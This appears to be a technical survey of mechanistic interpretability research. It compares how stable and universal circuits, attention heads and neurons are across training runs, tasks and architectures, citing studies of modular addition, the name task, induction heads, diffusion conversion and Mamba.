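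For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives five frequencies for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. However, the proof assumes that the logits are sums of $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the clock's formula, so one could derive the same numbers without using approximate cosets. The theorem gives a number of frequencies that is enough, but networks can learn many more. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about $n/2$ frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

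The preference for exact cosets is better evidence, since neither the clock nor the pizza gives an obvious reason to favour frequency 11 over frequency 10. But the researchers had already seen some of this preference when they broadened their idea. They originally expected networks to use the exact theorem, then found that networks often learned only one frequency with exact cosets alongside several others.

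The definition is also very permissive. Both $k_1$ and $k_2$ can be as large as $n$, so even the set of all numbers is an approximate coset. Any wave of one frequency is positive on an unbroken run of numbers in steps of $d$, so calling that run an approximate coset adds little to calling the neuron a wave. The more testable claim, that first-layer neurons are simple waves, held up well. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that their account applies to groups between simple cycles and full sets of rearrangements.

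### The same geometry but different outputs

Much the same team later made a stronger claim about intermediate quantities in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They studied the combined input, before ReLU, to all the first-layer neurons with one frequency. In networks with either constant or normal attention, two numbers were enough to describe more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed the pizza's disc. This was true even of a trained clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without an attention layer, the points formed a torus (the surface of a ring), which takes four numbers to describe and can be flattened into the disc.

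Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally, though results in their appendix complicate this. They compared large collections of networks with constant and normal attention, using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. The statistic was only about 0.02 to 0.03 for where in the input space neurons were most active, but about 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also responded partly to $a+b$ directly, as the clock requires. A pure clock is probably rare, but normal attention still changes how the network computes its answer.

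Whether these networks have converged on one solution depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| Weights, after relabelling neurons | No, because runs choose different frequencies |
| First-layer geometry | Yes for constant and normal attention; no when the embeddings arrive side by side |
| How logits respond to changes in $a$ and $b$ | No, this varies with attention |
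| General method of combining waves | Largely, in the networks that McCracken and colleagues examined |
| Answers | Yes, once they have learned the task perfectly |

The first row becomes less strict if we can relabel the input numbers as well as the neurons. Multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other, so two circuits with one frequency each become the same. Circuits with several frequencies usually remain different, because the same constant has to work for all of them. Modulo 59, for example, no constant turns frequencies 1 and 2 into 1 and 3.

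Much of the dispute is therefore about which differences matter, and that depends on the purpose. A researcher can ignore the difference between clock and pizza when estimating how many frequencies to look for, but not when predicting which sums will fail after removing all but one circle, because only the pizza's errors depend on $a-b$. More abstract descriptions usually make networks look more alike, so agreement at that level is informative only if the description still rules out some possible networks.

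### Putting a number on equivalence

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, offers a formal definition that leaves the strictness adjustable. A soft circuit gives every connection $e$ in a model $M$ a score for how much removing it changes a performance measure $L$ on a task:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big]$$

Here $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without that connection, and the average is over the task's examples. Let $K$ measure the similarity of two soft circuits, $c_s$ and $c_{s'}$. Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both circuits rank all connections in the same order. The two circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if $K(c_s, c_{s'}) \ge \alpha$.

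Circuit stability extends this to a whole task. One divides the task into subtasks $s$, possibly in several ways $\mathcal{S}$, and the model is $\varepsilon$-stable if the average similarity between subtasks exceeds $\varepsilon$ under every division:

$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Sun applied the definitions to ordinary addition in Gemma-2-2B, which has more than 79,000 connections between components. The 64 subtasks covered every combination of lengths for the two numbers, from one to eight digits each. The number of addition circuits in the model depends on the value chosen for $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, all the subtasks belonged to one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. As $\alpha$ approached 1,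 nearly every subtask became its own family.

The families seem to reflect a real difference. A model that fully used the fact that $a+b = b+a$ should be equally accurate whether the longer number comes first or second, but Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. This is a correlation, and Sun says only that a causal link is possible.

Despite its name, $\alpha$-equivalence is not an equivalence relation. At $\alpha = 0.6$, circuits A and C can each have a correlation of 0.65 with B but only 0.3 with each other. Grouping by linked pairs would still put all three in one family. The score also reflects only which connections matter, not what they compute, so a clock and a pizza that depend on the same connections could get a high score. Sun compared subtasks within one model, where every connection has an obvious counterpart. To compare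 two separately trained models, a researcher would first have to decide which of their heads correspond.

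## How far circuits stay the same within one architecture

To tell whether two networks share a circuit, researchers first need to know which circuit each one has. This can be unclear even for one behaviour in one trained network, because many different subgraphs may pass the same test.

### One model and one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every possible circuit in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that got every answer right.

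Each of these circuits also had many interpretations. The researchers described each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cut-off above which its activity counts as "true". For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs counts as OR with a low cut-off and as AND with a high one. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent sets of gates in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A set of neurons counted as a match if changing its activations had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto neurons.

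The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the search started from circuits, the median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation never narrowed the candidates to one.

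Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar ambiguity in pretrained language models, mainly GPT-2 small. For the name task, they searched the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components for a small set that could choose the right name with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the edges of the first circuit:

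$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections, and $R$ is the set of those in the first circuit. The number $\sigma(l_e)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search favours keeping connection $e$.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

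The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the 2,351 edges that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about half as many, roughly 46, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Eight other benchmarks gave similar pairs of circuits, which overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent. Without the penalty, the circuits from two searches with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent, nearly ten times the chance level. The search therefore selects certain edges more often than chance would, although it can find a circuit without most of them.

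Two separate circuits can both pass. Suppose circuit A raises the right name's logit by 3 relative to the wrong name's, circuit B also raises it by 3, and the rest of the model lowers it by 3. The full model then has a lead of $3 + 3 - 3 = 3$, and so does each circuit on its own. Removing either circuit from the full model leaves a lead of $3 - 3 = 0$, which is chance. Circuit A even passes Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, because removing edges worth $k$ from A leaves a lead of $3 - k$ in both the circuit and the model.

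Real networks are more complex than this, but the results follow the same pattern. Removing A leaves most of circuit B in the model (1,193 of its 1,289 edges), yet the model does no better than chance. Either something else in the model must be counteracting B, or B must depend heavily on the 96 edges it shares with A.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If the output is the sum of the parts' contributions, there can be more subgraphs than distinguishable outputs, so some subgraphs must produce nearly the same output. With enough subgraphs, at least one such pair will have few parts in common. This shows only that the two subgraphs match each other, and Chen and colleagues assume in their theorem that both also match the full model.

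The guarantee also disappears quickly as the test becomes stricter. Each head and each MLP block is one removable part in the proof, so GPT-2 small has 156 parts and at most about $6 \times 10^{45}$ subgraphs of any one size. If the test compares one number per prompt, and each number can take 1,000 distinguishable values, then fifteen prompts allow $10^{45}$ different outputs, so two subgraphs must produce the same outputs. With sixteen prompts there are more possible outputs than subgraphs, and the argument no longer applies.

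Stricter tests also make circuits more alike in practice. Chen and colleagues ran the Edge Pruning method from several random starting points. When a circuit only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34 per cent. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from weak tests. Arbitrary choices in the search also contribute to it. ACDC returned different circuits when the researchers changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer.

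### A three-edge circuit for the name task

In 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the same 11 edges appeared in every circuit, which would practically never happen by chance. A circuit of just three of these edges is enough to get the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head L10H7, and from L10H7 to the output.

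This route is surprising because L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the correct name's logit in the full model. The head's known behaviour may explain how the route works. The three edges carry nothing to its queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token. It would then lower the logit of every word in the sentence, and lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If this is right, the smallest circuit for the task relies on a mechanism that works only because the test has switched off the rest of the model.

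Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. Removing any two lowers it to about 31 per cent, which is hard to explain, since removing one edge should already break a chain. When the researchers excluded all three edges from the search, it no longer found circuits with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

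The search found good circuits without the core components once the researchers split the prompts by whether the right name comes first or second. But each half is easier than the full task, because a circuit can always output the first name, or always the second, without detecting which name occurs twice. The evidence therefore fits a small core that the search keeps finding, surrounded by many interchangeable connections. It is much less clear whether GPT-2 small normally uses this core to solve the task.

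Chen and colleagues say that many alternative circuits are already active side by side in the intact model, unlike the backup heads of the name circuit, which take over when other heads are missing. However, the test that identifies a circuit sets more than 95 per cent of the connections to zero. It shows that a route can produce the answer, but not how much the intact model relies on it.

### One model and several tasks

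If circuits are reusable parts, tasks that call for similar steps should share them. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported an early example in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024). In GPT-2 medium, the circuit for the name task shared 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of listed objects. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to behave more as they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent.

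Two tasks' circuits may overlap because the tasks use the same algorithm, or because both need components that almost every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) includes tasks with little in common to separate these explanations. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. The study covered five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

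For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every component and took the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these. Two measures then describe the result. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

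Specificity compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of other tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit, and there are $T$ tasks, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Li and Subramani did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single MLP neurons. The table gives the results for two ways of scoring the parts, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate the effect of patching.

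| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks stay much the same from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much harm as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are less consistent across examples but more specific to their task. This contrast held when the researchers replaced outputs with their averages instead of zero. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

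The circuits' contents help explain the large overlap between tasks. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10 per cent of these parts has 24. With EAP-IG, nearly all of the 24 are MLP blocks. Any two such circuits must overlap heavily, because each contains most of the model's MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, the logic task and the name task had identical circuits.

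The low consistency of neurons may also partly reflect how large the circuits were. Ten per cent of Gemma-2-2B's neurons is about 24,000, far more than the few hundred that Arora and colleagues needed for subject-verb agreement. Many of the neurons in an example's circuit may therefore contribute almost nothing and differ from the next example's for no important reason. But neurons were reused much less than components at every circuit size, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

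### Shared parts and shared functions

Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. The shared heads are more remarkable than the shared blocks. The model has only 28 blocks, and an example's circuit typically contains 17 to 28 of them. If the blocks for each task were chosen at random in those numbers, about four would still appear in all six circuits. With heads chosen at random, it would be very rare for even one of the model's 672 to appear in all six.

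The three heads do different things:

- L4H10 is an attention sink. It gives 76 per cent of its attention to the token that marks the beginning of the text.
- L15H18 gives 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, and often to the tokens that matter for the task: 34 per cent to the digits in addition, and 47 per cent to the names in the name task.
- L9H21 divides its attention between the first token and the body, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

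Only L15H18 seems to perform a reused function, perhaps "find the items that this task is about". This is uncertain because the evidence covers where the head attends but not what it writes.

Sharing a component is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share a motif. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, and two tasks can both need the block while using different neurons in it. The neuron circuits of different tasks barely overlap, which suggests that this is common. The one clear exception was the pair of science-question tasks from the same benchmark. A stronger case for a shared motif needs evidence that the component does the same job in both tasks. Merullo and colleagues came closer to this by adjusting four heads than by counting shared heads, because the adjustment changed behaviour in a way that would be expected if the tasks shared an algorithm.

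Li and Subramani also took the components that appeared in every example's circuit and separated those shared by two tasks from those specific to one. Removing the shared components usually reduced accuracy the most, but addition was an exception. Removing the components specific to addition cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. At least one task therefore seems to have its own mechanism at the level of whole components.

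EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. By this measure, changing the scoring method alters a circuit more than changing the task does, so the overlap between two published circuits means little unless the researchers used the same method for both.

### The same architecture trained again

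Comparing separate training runs also requires deciding which parts correspond. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by where they attend. They trained 1,210 GPT-style models from scratch in 26 configurations. The 24 configurations with 2, 4 or 8 layers had 50 runs each, and the two versions of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers, had 5 each. Within a configuration, only the random seed differed.

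The researchers gave each model the same 100 prompts and recorded each head's table of attention weights. Token positions mean the same thing in every model, so these tables are directly comparable even when the models order their heads differently. For head $h$ in run $m$, the stability score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\ \max_{h'}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h^m(p),\ A_{h'}^n(p)\big)$$

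Here $N$ is the number of runs, $P$ is the set of prompts and $A(p)$ is the attention table for prompt $p$, written as one long vector. The formula finds the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of each of the other runs and averages the similarities. A score of 1 means every run has a head with exactly the same pattern.

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable again. In all the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly. A head's best match was usually in the same layer, but for middle-layer heads it was sometimes in a neighbouring layer.

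In GPT-2 small, that middle range includes the induction and S-inhibition heads of the name circuit. The most interesting heads in this well-known circuit may therefore be among the hardest to find again in a separately trained copy of the model. Bali and colleagues also found some sign that unstable heads matter relatively more for predictions in deeper layers, but the correlations were small and noisy.

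### What affects the stability of heads

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, had the clearest effect. Bali and colleagues trained matching models with Adam, a standard optimiser, and with AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the main update. Heads were clearly more stable with AdamW in models with 8 or 12 layers and in all models without MLPs, but the gain was small in shallow models with MLPs. Text prediction barely changed, so two models can perform equally well but differ in how reproducible their heads are.

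Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in every configuration with at least four layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which supports the idea that growing weights make heads diverge, although weight decay could help in other ways.

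Scores also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, partly because the measure gives even unrelated heads higher scores on short prompts. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the first token necessarily agree on the first two tokens and differ on all later ones. The cosine between their tables is therefore $2/n$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

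A similar problem affects the comparison between layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. If most heads in a layer attend to the first token, each will match a head in another run almost perfectly, whatever else it does. High scores in the early and late layers may therefore partly reflect a lack of variety. A fairer comparison would subtract the similarity between a head and a randomly chosen head in the same layer, much as Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a chance level when they searched for universal neurons.

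The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads that write to it, which would help explain how models with different heads make similar predictions. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream with a different statistic, which is unaffected by rotations of the activations, so the stream's scores are not on the same scale as the heads' scores. The method for heads also does not account for what the heads write to the stream.

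### Longer training and larger models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for several simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities and the kinds of heads that support them appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. The particular heads in a circuit changed during training, and one head could take over another's role, but the algorithm they carried out together persisted.

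Models of different sizes often used the same algorithm and the same types of component. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and a circuit could grow or shrink considerably while its algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who knew the circuit in a small model could therefore predict which roles to look for in a larger one, but not which heads would fill them or how many there would be.

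Li and Subramani studied a much longer training run, of about 4 trillion tokens, for OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. At ten points in training, they measured how much each task's examples relied on the same components. Under a strict definition, which counted only components found in at least 95 per cent of examples, reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 per cent depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run, reuse was 19 to 26 per cent on the name task and lower on the others.

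This does not contradict Tigges and colleagues, because a model can keep the same algorithm while using different heads for different examples. But this suggests that a fixed list of heads describes a model less well as training continues.

Before the final stage of training, which used a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, removing a large name circuit (components from the top 30 per cent) did much more damage than removing an equal number of random components. After that stage, the difference fell from 50–70 per cent of the model's original accuracy to 9–13 per cent. The model may have spread the task over more components, or the search may have become worse at finding the important ones. In either case, a circuit found before the final stage needs checking again afterwards.

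### Which scale is most stable

On this evidence, macro-circuits are the most stable scale, but only when they are identified by their algorithm and the roles within it. They are among the least stable when identified by their exact edges, because two searches of the same model can return almost entirely different circuits. Attention heads are the next most stable. Their general types recur, and many heads have close matches in other training runs, but the matches are weakest in the middle layers, and a role can move from one head to another. Single neurons are the least stable. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1 to 4 per cent of them recur across training runs.

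This ranking arises partly because networks look more alike when they are described more abstractly, as they did for modular addition. The evidence that algorithms persist also comes mainly from one study of a few simple tasks.

The two nearly separate circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the name task would allow a sharper test of whether circuits with different wiring carry out the same algorithm. The comparison so far covers only their edges, not the steps they carry out. The original name circuit passes on separate signals for the repeated name and its position, and researchers could reverse each signal in both new circuits. If both respond in the same way, the algorithm is stable despite the different wiring. Different responses would mean that the model has more than one way to solve the task, and that the algorithm researchers find depends on which circuit the search returns.

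## Whether the classes carry over to other architectures

Two models that differ only in their random starting weights end up with different neurons and heads. A difference between two architectures is therefore weak evidence that architecture matters unless it is larger than the difference between two such models. Few comparisons include that baseline, and many use models that were also trained on different data.

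### Heads that share keys and values

In ordinary multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which heads keep their own queries but share keys and values within groups. This saves memory on long texts. If a layer has $h$ query heads and $n$ sets of keys and values, each group has $r = h/n$ heads, and head $i$ computes

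$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i\, K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two sets of keys and values, so heads 0 to 5 share one set and heads 6 to 11 share the other.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that a model's attention design affects how concentrated its circuits are more than its size does. The study compares three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed the highest-scoring attention heads one after another and counted how many removals caused 80 per cent damage on each task.

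| Model | Name task | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts its whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, while ordinary attention spreads them over tens to hundreds. The counts only partly fit this conclusion. Pythia, which uses ordinary attention, needs only two to five removals on the name task, and Pythia-6.9B needs either 4 or 93 on factual recall, depending on which facts are tested. For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text gives eight removals for factual recall, but its table gives one.

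The counts may not measure the same thing in the two families. Venkatesh's ablation sets values to zero, and in Qwen several heads share those values. If one removal disables a whole group, it disables six query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could then disable up to 36 heads, more than the 22 needed for induction in Pythia-1.4B.

Another doubt is that the critical head in the two larger Qwen models is in the first layer, for both the name task and factual recall. Every later layer depends on the first, so removing this head might damage almost anything the model does. Removing the first MLP block in GPT-2 small also wrecks the name task, though that block isn't a mechanism for tracking names. As a control on the name task, Venkatesh removed a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. Removing the critical head while the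 model processes unrelated text would better test whether the head belongs to a circuit for these tasks.

Model family could also explain the difference. Pythia and Qwen2.5 had different training data, tokenizers and training recipes, as Venkatesh acknowledges. The factual prompts also differed, since Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions. Grouped-query attention can't explain all of the variation either. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B both have seven query heads per group, but the smaller model's critical head for the name task is in its last layer instead of its first. To isolate the effect of the attention design, researchers would need to train the same model with and without shared keys and values.

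### Induction in dense and mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. OLMoE picks 8 of 64, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. A model without experts is called dense.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in both kinds. The test prompts were 256 tokens long and contained a random pair A B, filler, and then A again. Xu selected heads that paid at least 50 times as much attention to B as to a typical position. Xu removed the selected heads together and, as a control, removed an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was B.

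| Model | Heads removed | Before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (dense) | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B (dense) | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Xu concludes that a circuit of three to six heads is necessary for induction in every model tested, but in Xu's own data Pythia 410M has 11 heads above the threshold. Some of the evidence is also weak. OLMo 1B answered only 20 of 2,000 prompts correctly before the circuit was removed, and one afterwards. In OLMoE, removing random heads did nearly three quarters as much damage as removing the chosen ones. The effect of removing random heads can also vary widely. In a related test that removed more heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36.05 per cent depending on which random heads were removed. The evidence is stronger on ordinary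 web text, where removing OLMoE's four chosen heads reduced accuracy on repeated tokens 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

Induction heads survive the change to a mixture of experts, which is not very surprising because the change affects the MLP blocks and leaves the attention blocks alone. A harder test would be whether the families of MLP neurons also survive.

Xu's results also conflict with Venkatesh's. Venkatesh found no working induction in Pythia-160M, because its predictions on repeated random tokens were worse than chance. Xu found two heads in the same model whose removal cut accuracy from 4.7 to 0.05 per cent. Both results can be right, since a model can rank the correct token first in one prompt out of twenty and still give it a very low probability in the others. Xu counted correct top predictions, which a small change in the logits can eliminate, while Venkatesh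 measured the loss. The difference in measures may also partly explain why three heads seem to carry induction in Pythia-1B but 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Researchers need to use the same measure for both models before they attribute a difference in concentration to architecture.

In Xu's table, accuracy reached its lowest point after removing two heads in OLMo 1B, four in OLMoE and 11 in Pythia 1B. But the table covers only one trained copy of each model, so the random starting weights could explain the differences. Xu also trained a small model six times on a task that required finding a code word earlier in the text. In one run, the model relied on four heads in the first layer, and removing all the heads in the last two layers had little effect. In another run, heads in the last two layers were important too.

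Simple roles seem to carry over between model families better than whole circuits do. In all three of the larger models, removing the previous-token heads nearly or completely eliminated induction, as the standard account predicts. On tasks with more steps, such as the name task, different families relied mainly on different attention patterns, according to companion work summarised by Xu. A search for the pattern that matters in one family can therefore miss the circuit in another. If this holds up, a researcher can expect to find previous-token and induction heads in a new model but can't assume that a familiar task will use them in the same way.

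### Converting a model to masked diffusion

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks, fills them in over several steps and can attend to text on both sides of each blank. Developers can make one by continuing to train an autoregressive model. This allows an unusually close comparison because the two models have the same layers and one starts from the other's weights.

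Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two such pairs: Qwen2.5-7B, which became Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B, which became DiffuLLaMA. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated influence. They then measured each pair's overlap, again as a share of all the connections in either set, and the average depth of the influence:

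$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

where $A_\ell$ is the total influence in layer $\ell$. Two of the tasks depend mainly on earlier text: the name task and choosing a year later than a given one. The other two need constraints from the whole sequence. One is Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and the other is filling a gap in a passage.

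| Task | Overlap, Qwen to Dream | Depth, Qwen to Dream | Overlap, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA | Depth, LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 19.3% | 17.5 → 20.4 | 8.8% | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 29.0% | 18.7 → 14.4 | 5.4% | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.8% | 16.5 → 4.8 | 3.2% | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap | 22.5% | 13.7 → 3.8 | 1.8% | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The two kinds of task differ in how far influence moved between layers. On the tasks that need the whole sequence, it moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs. On the others it moved by less than 6 layers, and on the name task it moved slightly later. Overlap in connections does not distinguish the two kinds, since Dream kept more of Qwen's connections for filling a gap than for the name task.

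An overlap of 19.3 per cent means that about 324 of each model's 1,000 connections were the same. Removing these shared connections reduced accuracy on the name task to 28.1 per cent, while removing the same number at random from the remaining connections left it at 92.4 per cent.

However, a model can keep connections without its components keeping their roles. Kong and colleagues translated the output of influential components into tokens, and in Qwen and LLaMA several attention heads clearly favoured people's names. DiffuLLaMA kept such heads. Dream preserved a share of connections more than twice as large as DiffuLLaMA's on the name task, but its influential components favoured words such as "Browser" and "Kremlin". These translations are only a rough guide to what a component does, but they suggest that researchers can't tell from a list of shared connections whether a class of heads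 has survived.

Kong and colleagues used only examples that both models in a pair got right, about 20 per cent of the Countdown problems. They also point out that the conversion changed the objective, the data and the way the model produces text at once. To tell how much of the shift comes from diffusion, they would need to continue training the original model in the ordinary way for equally long and compare the two shifts.

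### Mamba, a model without attention

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that keeps a summary of fixed size, the state, as it reads. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, but Mamba has only what remains in this state. For one channel of a layer, with input $x_i$ and output $y_i$ at position $i$, the update is

$$h_i = a_i \circ h_{i-1} + b_i\, x_i, \qquad y_i = c_i \cdot h_i$$

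The vector $a_i$ sets how much of each part of the old state to keep, $b_i$ sets where to write the new input, and $c_i$ sets how to read the result. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. Mamba computes all three vectors from the current input, so what it keeps in the state depends on that input. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it.

There are no heads here, but repeatedly substituting the first equation into itself gives something similar to an attention pattern:

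$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = c_i \cdot \big(a_i \circ a_{i-1} \circ \cdots \circ a_{j+1} \circ b_j\big)$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much position $j$ contributes to position $i$, with $c_i$ acting like a query and $b_j$ like a key. Unlike attention weights, these numbers can be negative and need not add up to one. They also tend to shrink with distance. If the model keeps 90 per cent of the state at each step, about 12 per cent of an input remains after 20 tokens.

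A table of these numbers could take the place of a head when computing a role score, such as the previous-token score. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) averages such tables into one per layer. Averaging is convenient but could hide the differences a classification needs, just as averaging the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer would blend a previous-token head with an induction head.

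Another option is to treat a layer's state as the component and patch it directly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did this to find out how a Mamba model with 130 million parameters completes A B … A with B:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a prompt that had a different token in place of B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the logit of B the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had almost none.
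2. They then patched the inputs to layer 17's state one position at a time. Only the position just after B made a large difference.
3. Finally, they patched what the convolution reads at that position. Changing either A or B had a large effect, so the convolution combines the two before writing them into the state. The second A can then retrieve B.

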